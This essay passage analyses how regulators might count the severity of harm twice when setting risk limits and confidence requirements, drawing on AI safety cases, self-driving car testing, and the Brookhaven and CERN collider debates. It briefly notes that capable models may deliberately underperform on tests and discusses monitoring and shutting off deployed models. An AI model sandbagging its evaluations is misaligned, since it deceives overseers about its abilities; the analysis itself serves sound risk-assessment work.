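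Their main objection is that developers treat what they have found as if it were all there is to find. A test shows only the minimum a model can do, because users may later get more out of it, and capable models may deliberately do badly on tests. Developers also guard against the dangers they can foresee, which may not be all of them. Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that it wasn't overlooking any substantial danger, but left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because nobody understood it well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a low estimate of the risk would justify leaving it out, but poor understanding does not.

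They want developers to estimate the separate chances of failing to anticipate a dangerous ability, to detect it and to protect against it. If these chances are 2%, 5% and 10%, and are independent, there is about a 16% chance of at least one failure. If one or more failures would mean a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe, this adds about 1 in 620 to the overall probability. A developer that had estimated 1 in 10,000 from the dangers on its list would have left out most of the risk.

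Collman and colleagues mainly ask for one estimate of the total risk, including the developer's own ignorance, and say that developers should stop when it exceeds the expected benefits. That would count severity once, although their wording may sound like a call for both stricter limits and stronger evidence.

It is unclear whether anyone can produce the estimate. Collman and colleagues think developers should give a number even if it's a guess, and improve it as they learn more. Caputo and colleagues also prefer numbers where possible, but they warn that some estimates have unacceptably wide error bars and recommend describing scenarios in those cases. They consider cybersecurity a promising place to start, because there are records of past attacks and small harms will probably come before large ones. A rough estimate can still be enough. If experts put a risk between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000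 and the limit is one in a million, the developer should stop, because the whole range is above the limit. If their range runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, it includes the limit, so it doesn't show whether the risk is too high.

Companies also have an incentive to report low risk estimates. Collman and colleagues suspect that an honest estimate would put investors off, and Koessler and colleagues accept that a risk limit could make the problem worse, because a company would know what figure it had to stay below. This is a separate reason to demand independent evidence, and perhaps more of it where a refusal would cost the company more. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each assessor only one step of an attack. For a biological weapon, five people might separately estimate the effect of AI on having the idea, acquiring the agent, growing it, preparing it and releasing it. This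 makes it harder for any of them to aim for a particular total. But if each assessor raises their estimate because so many people could die, the increases will multiply, as in Nichols and Zeckhauser's example of five doubled factors.

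## When does the combination become an unjustified ban?

A regulator who tightens both standards may end up refusing every system that developers submit. That alone doesn't prove the standards are too strict.

Perhaps nobody has collected the evidence yet. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a self-driving car causes at most about one death per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, whose figures Strigini (2021) cites, calculated that this would take 275 million miles of test driving, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driven around the clock. A new company won't have done this much testing, but it could if it were determined to.

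Or perhaps no developer could collect the evidence, however safe the system. With a limit a hundred times lower, the same 100 cars would have to drive for 1,250 years. Even a car that could never kill anyone would fail, so a regulator who accepted only test driving as evidence would in effect be banning self-driving cars. Such a ban can still be right if nobody can tell the safe systems from ones that would kill thousands of people. HSE's precautionary policy is meant for cases like that.

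Finally, the systems may simply be too dangerous, in which case the regulator should refuse them.

### A test for double counting

A refusal is due to double counting only if it depends on the repeated adjustment. The regulator can check this by removing that adjustment, keeping all the real doubt about the safety case, and seeing whether the decision changes. This usually means comparing the limit with the overall probability of harm. The check should also keep any separate reason for caution, such as harm that the limit leaves out.

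In the earlier example, the regulator refused a model that could help someone attack a city's water supply because it was 99% confident in the safety claim but demanded 99.9%, given that a thousand people could die. Without that demand, the model would pass if the probability of an attack, assuming the claim is false, were below about 1 in 2,000. The refusal was due to double counting if that probability was 1 in 10,000, but right if it was 1 in 100.

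Wrongly refusing the model could lead to more deaths. In the safer case, the overall probability is about 1 in 170,000, so the model would kill an average of 0.006 people a year. If it would also save one life a year by helping engineers secure the water supply, refusing it would result in about 0.99 more deaths a year on average. Even in the more dangerous case, the model would kill only about 0.1 people a year on average, fewer than it would save. A critic could reasonably say that the limit is too strict for such a useful model, which is a different objection from double counting.

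Regulators approved the Sizewell B reactor even though the evidence for its software proved too weak for their original requirement. They remained doubtful about the software, but dropped a requirement that the plant turned out not to need. If they had insisted on it only because a reactor accident would be so terrible, they would have counted the severity of an accident twice, and Britain would have lost the reactor's electricity as a result. Without a record of how confident they were, though, we can't check their decision numerically.

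Keeping the real doubt in the calculation can also turn an approval into a refusal. Under the hypothetical schedule, 95% confidence was enough to approve the model that could help attack a hospital. But its overall probability of harm was about 1 in 680, above the limit of 1 in 1,000.

### How much can trials show?

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show that p is below a limit L, a developer therefore needs roughly this many trials without a failure:

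n ≈ ln(1/doubt) / L

| Limit | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence | 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 6,900 | 13,800 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,000 | 690,000 | 1.4 million |

Showing with 99.9% confidence that the risk is below the lower limit takes 150 times as many trials as showing with 99% confidence that it is below the higher one. The lower limit multiplies the number of trials by 100, and the extra confidence multiplies it by only 1.5. A regulator who raises the required confidence may be counting severity twice, but the increase will rarely amount to a ban if the developer can run realistic trials cheaply.

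The extra confidence may also add little safety, because a long run of successes limits how wrong the claim could be. After 4,600 trials without a failure, someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would put the overall probability of failure at about 1 in 4,600, already far below the limit of 1 in 1,000.

These numbers depend on assumptions that more trials can't test, such as the assumption that the trials represent real use. Bishop and colleagues (2011) point out that doubt about such assumptions is generally harder to quantify and is likely to involve expert judgment.

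Suppose there is a 2% chance that the trials don't represent real use, in which case they provide no evidence about the system's safety. Confidence then can't exceed 98%, however many trials are run, so a requirement of 99.9% would exclude every system tested this way, including perfect ones. Whether that is justified depends on how dangerous the system would be if the trials were unrepresentative. If it would fail once in 50 uses, the 2% doubt adds 1 in 2,500 to the overall probability of failure. The system could still meet a limit of 1 in 1,000, so refusing it for lack of confidence would be a mistake. It couldn't meet a limit of 1 in 100,000, so the confidence requirement wouldn't be needed to refuse it.

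More successful trials can even reduce confidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied what happens when an assessor suspects that trials aren't independent. A self-driving car might do well for a long time and then make several mistakes in a row when driving conditions change. A long run of successes could therefore mean that the car is safe, or that it hasn't yet met the conditions it can't handle. Salako and Zhao found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence and makes the most cautious assumptions that fit the evidence will eventually become less confident as successes accumulate. In some cases, the assessor would have been more confident after a few failures than after none, possibly because isolated failures are evidence that failures don't come in clusters.

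METR's doubt about whether Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk is of this kind, so repeating the same tests wouldn't remove it.

### Confidence in long arguments

AI developers can't usually run realistic trials of a disaster, so their safety cases combine many claims. The seven-part fragment that Barrett and colleagues examined concerned new types of cyberattack carried out with AI. Its claim was that the developer would detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days. The developer had to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within the next five, and shut off the model within one more. The other four parts were supporting assumptions.

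Barrett and colleagues needed 99.3% confidence in each part of a safety case fragment to have 95% confidence in the whole fragment, and they thought this would be extremely difficult to achieve. For 99.9% confidence in the fragment, each part would need about 99.986%. The fragment was only a small piece of a safety case. If a full case had 70 parts, all independent and each held with 99.3% confidence, confidence in the whole case would be only about 61%.

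Barrett and colleagues caution that the parts may not be independent. For example, the same team and budget might support both the monitoring and the shutdown. If all seven parts would succeed or fail together, 95% confidence in each would be enough. One of their two methods, which adds the parts' chances of failure, doesn't need independence, although they list it as an assumption. The chance that at least one part fails can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, so 99.3% confidence in each part is always enough and may be more than necessary.

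In this fragment, a single false claim defeats the conclusion, whereas a developer with several different arguments for the same claim would need less confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues also point out that a more thorough case can get a lower score. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in a single broad claim, and a colleague splits it into seven narrower claims and is 98% confident in each. If the seven claims are independent, confidence in the whole falls to 87%, though nobody has learned that the system is more dangerous, so a regulator who rejects the second version is penalizing the developer for showing more of the reasoning.

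The calculated confidence is therefore a weak basis for a ban. Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby advised using such figures mainly for less critical systems, but a regulator who requires more confidence for more severe harms relies on the figures most for the most critical systems. Bloomfield and Rushby have since published a new method, so a safety case that fails under the old calculation might pass under the new one. Barrett and colleagues consider it an open question whether any practical method can reach the confidence that the most serious harms would require.

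### Brookhaven

Particle colliders are a good test case because the feared harm was the end of all life on Earth. At Brookhaven, the main worry was strangelets, which are lumps of hypothetical matter.

Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature, and physicists used this to set bounds on the risk. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), Dar, De Rújula and Heinz reasoned that strangelets made in space would end up inside new stars and make them explode. Astronomers see few such explosions, which gave the bound of 2 in 100 million that Kent criticised. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues relied on the Moon's survival through billions of years of cosmic rays. Their bounds ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on the assumptions.

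Kent pointed out that the highest of these bounds allows for 60,000 expected deaths. An earlier version of the review had described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues removed such remarks, declined to say what bound would be acceptable, and relied on theoretical arguments that strangelets wouldn't form.

Kent's objection counts severity once, because it only asks whether society would accept as many certain deaths as a bound allows on average.

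Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, also argued that we need at least as much confidence in a bound's assumptions as the bound itself expresses. For a bound of 2 in 100 million, that means 99.999998% confidence. Some of the assumptions were open to question. For example, the Moon's surface contains a lot of iron, but the collider would smash gold into gold. If only collisions between very heavy nuclei made strangelets, the Moon's survival would not help show that the collider was safe.

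Kent is right about anyone who relies on the bound alone, because the bound doesn't limit the risk if an assumption is false. But requiring the same confidence before running the collider would treat a false assumption as certain disaster. Jaffe and colleagues replied that the loopholes, even if real, wouldn't make dangerous strangelets any more likely. If a false assumption left a one in a million chance of disaster, 2% doubt about the assumptions would add only 2 in 100 million to the risk. A regulator who still insisted on 99.999998% confidence because everyone could die would be counting those deaths twice. Kent didn't do this. He looked for flaws in the bounds and explicitly did not argue that the risk was too high.

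Kent also answered the complaint that such strict standards are "impossibly Utopian", arguing that more theoretical research, perhaps with some cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have tightened the bounds a great deal. On this view, the standard had not been met because nobody had seriously tried to meet it.

Later work partly supports this. As Ord and colleagues recount, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed in 2005 that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because if it had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe that. By then the collider had been running for five years, justified by the flawed argument. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate put the risk below one in a trillion a year. At face value, that bound just meets HSE's limit when extended to all of humanity, but it is a thousand times higher than Kent's limit.

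### CERN

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN raised a different fear, that it would create a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how the case for its safety kept changing. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that this one might. A 2003 CERN report then relied on the theory that small black holes evaporate at once, but a leading physicist questioned that theory the following year.

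Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, built a case in layers, each of which assumes that the previous one has failed:

- Tiny black holes should decay almost instantly.
- If they didn't, most would start out with an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made charged ones too, which would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, and both are still here.
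- If they were stable and also lost their charge, they would either grow too slowly to matter during the Sun's lifetime or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk but didn't give a probability, so Ord and colleagues applied their equation for flawed arguments. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, would then have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume this without an argument, and concluded that the safety report shouldn't settle the question.

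Their reasoning passes the test for double counting because the number of deaths is used only to set the limit. The rest of their caution comes from doubt about whether the argument is correct, which is reasonable even in physics. They cite the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out an important reaction.

The weakest point is the 0.15%. For a disaster to happen, the collider would have to make black holes, which would then have to be stable, lose their charge and grow quickly. If the safety argument was flawed and each of these steps had a 1 in 10 chance, the chance of disaster would be 0.01%, well below what was needed. The 1 in 10 figures are made up, and one mistake in our physics could affect several steps at once. But Ord and colleagues said they were open to an argument of this kind. They wanted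 further analysis, and a few months of analysis would have been a much smaller loss than a permanent ban, under which the collider would never have found the Higgs boson.

Some people objected that the same reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't somehow destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that when there is no plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the expected losses cancel out. This reply works only if the two options are compared. A regulator who demands near certainty that dropping the pencil is safe, without considering the risk of not dropping it, would have to ban dropping it. Similarly, a regulator who demands near certainty that approving an AI model is safe, but ignores the risks of refusing it, would have to refuse it.

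### Meeting a strict bar without lowering it

If the doubt is real, developers can often reduce it or make it less dangerous. One way is to support the same conclusion with several arguments, as Giddings and Mangano did. If three independent arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in a million. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake that would undermine all three, the chance that they all fail is about 1 in 1,000. Kent warned of this kind of shared mistake in the Brookhaven case, where the bounds from the Moon and stars also relied on theory.

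People can also share blind spots. Johnson notes that all five members of CERN's safety group came from its theory division, and that a physicist who worked on a safety report later called such reviews a "foregone conclusion". Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations and setting up a separate team to attack the argument.

A developer can also add a backup claim. Strigini observes that safety analyses often already contain material that would support one. Suppose the city water model would have a 1 in 100 chance of enabling an attack if its main claim were false. The developer then restricts the dangerous abilities to vetted water engineers, which reduces that chance to 1 in 10,000 if the restriction works. Even with a 1% chance that it doesn't, the overall probability falls from about 1 in 9,500 to about 1 in 140,000, which meets the limit. The regulator is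 still only 99% confident in the main claim, but without the backup it would need to be 99.95% confident for the model to meet the limit.

Strigini notes that backup claims add little once a system has a long safe record, because the record itself rules out the worst possibilities.

The third approach is to build up that record gradually. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes introducing a new type of system in stages. Each stage is small enough to keep the risk acceptable, and its results are used to justify the next. Suppose a regulator is 90% sure that a self-driving van is almost perfectly safe, but has no idea how dangerous it is if that belief is wrong. The chance of an accident in the first 1,000 trips could be as high as 10%. If there isn't one, the chance of an accident in the next 1,000 trips is at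 most about 2.6%. After 10,000 safe trips, the chance for the next 1,000 is at most about 0.4%.

Rushby says in *Indefeasible Assurance* that aviation already works roughly like this. When a new type of aircraft enters service, only a few are flying, and flight tests give enough confidence for the first six months. Experience from those months then gives confidence for the next six, when more are flying. If something goes wrong, regulators can ground the fleet, as they did with the Boeing 787.

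Developers who keep changing a system lose some of this evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for carrying evidence over from an earlier version, but these methods rely on an assumption, for example that the change was an improvement. AI developers often replace their models within months, so they would have to justify such an assumption each time.

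### When the first accident is the last

Operating in stages limits the number of accidents, but not necessarily the chance of the first one. If the van is dangerous, it will probably crash sooner or later, but starting small lets the regulator stop operations after one crash instead of a hundred. That benefit disappears if the first accident would kill everyone. A 10% chance that the system is dangerous could then mean up to a 10% chance of extinction, however slowly the developer expands its use.

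Proceeding in stages can still help with irreversible harm if smaller failures come first. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether a risk model correctly predicts minor accidents, which are more common. This works if the minor accidents have the same causes as the disaster. At Brookhaven there might have been no warning, since a single strangelet could have been enough to cause the disaster. Starting at a lower energy wouldn't obviously have been safer, because Jaffe and colleagues thought strangelets were, if anything, more likely at lower energies.

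For AI, much depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can release it to a few users, watch for misuse and shut it off. Barrett and colleagues point out that this shifts some of the uncertainty to the monitoring, since nobody can be sure of noticing a type of attack that has never happened. If the company lets people download the model, it can't get the copies back, so it needs strong enough evidence before release.
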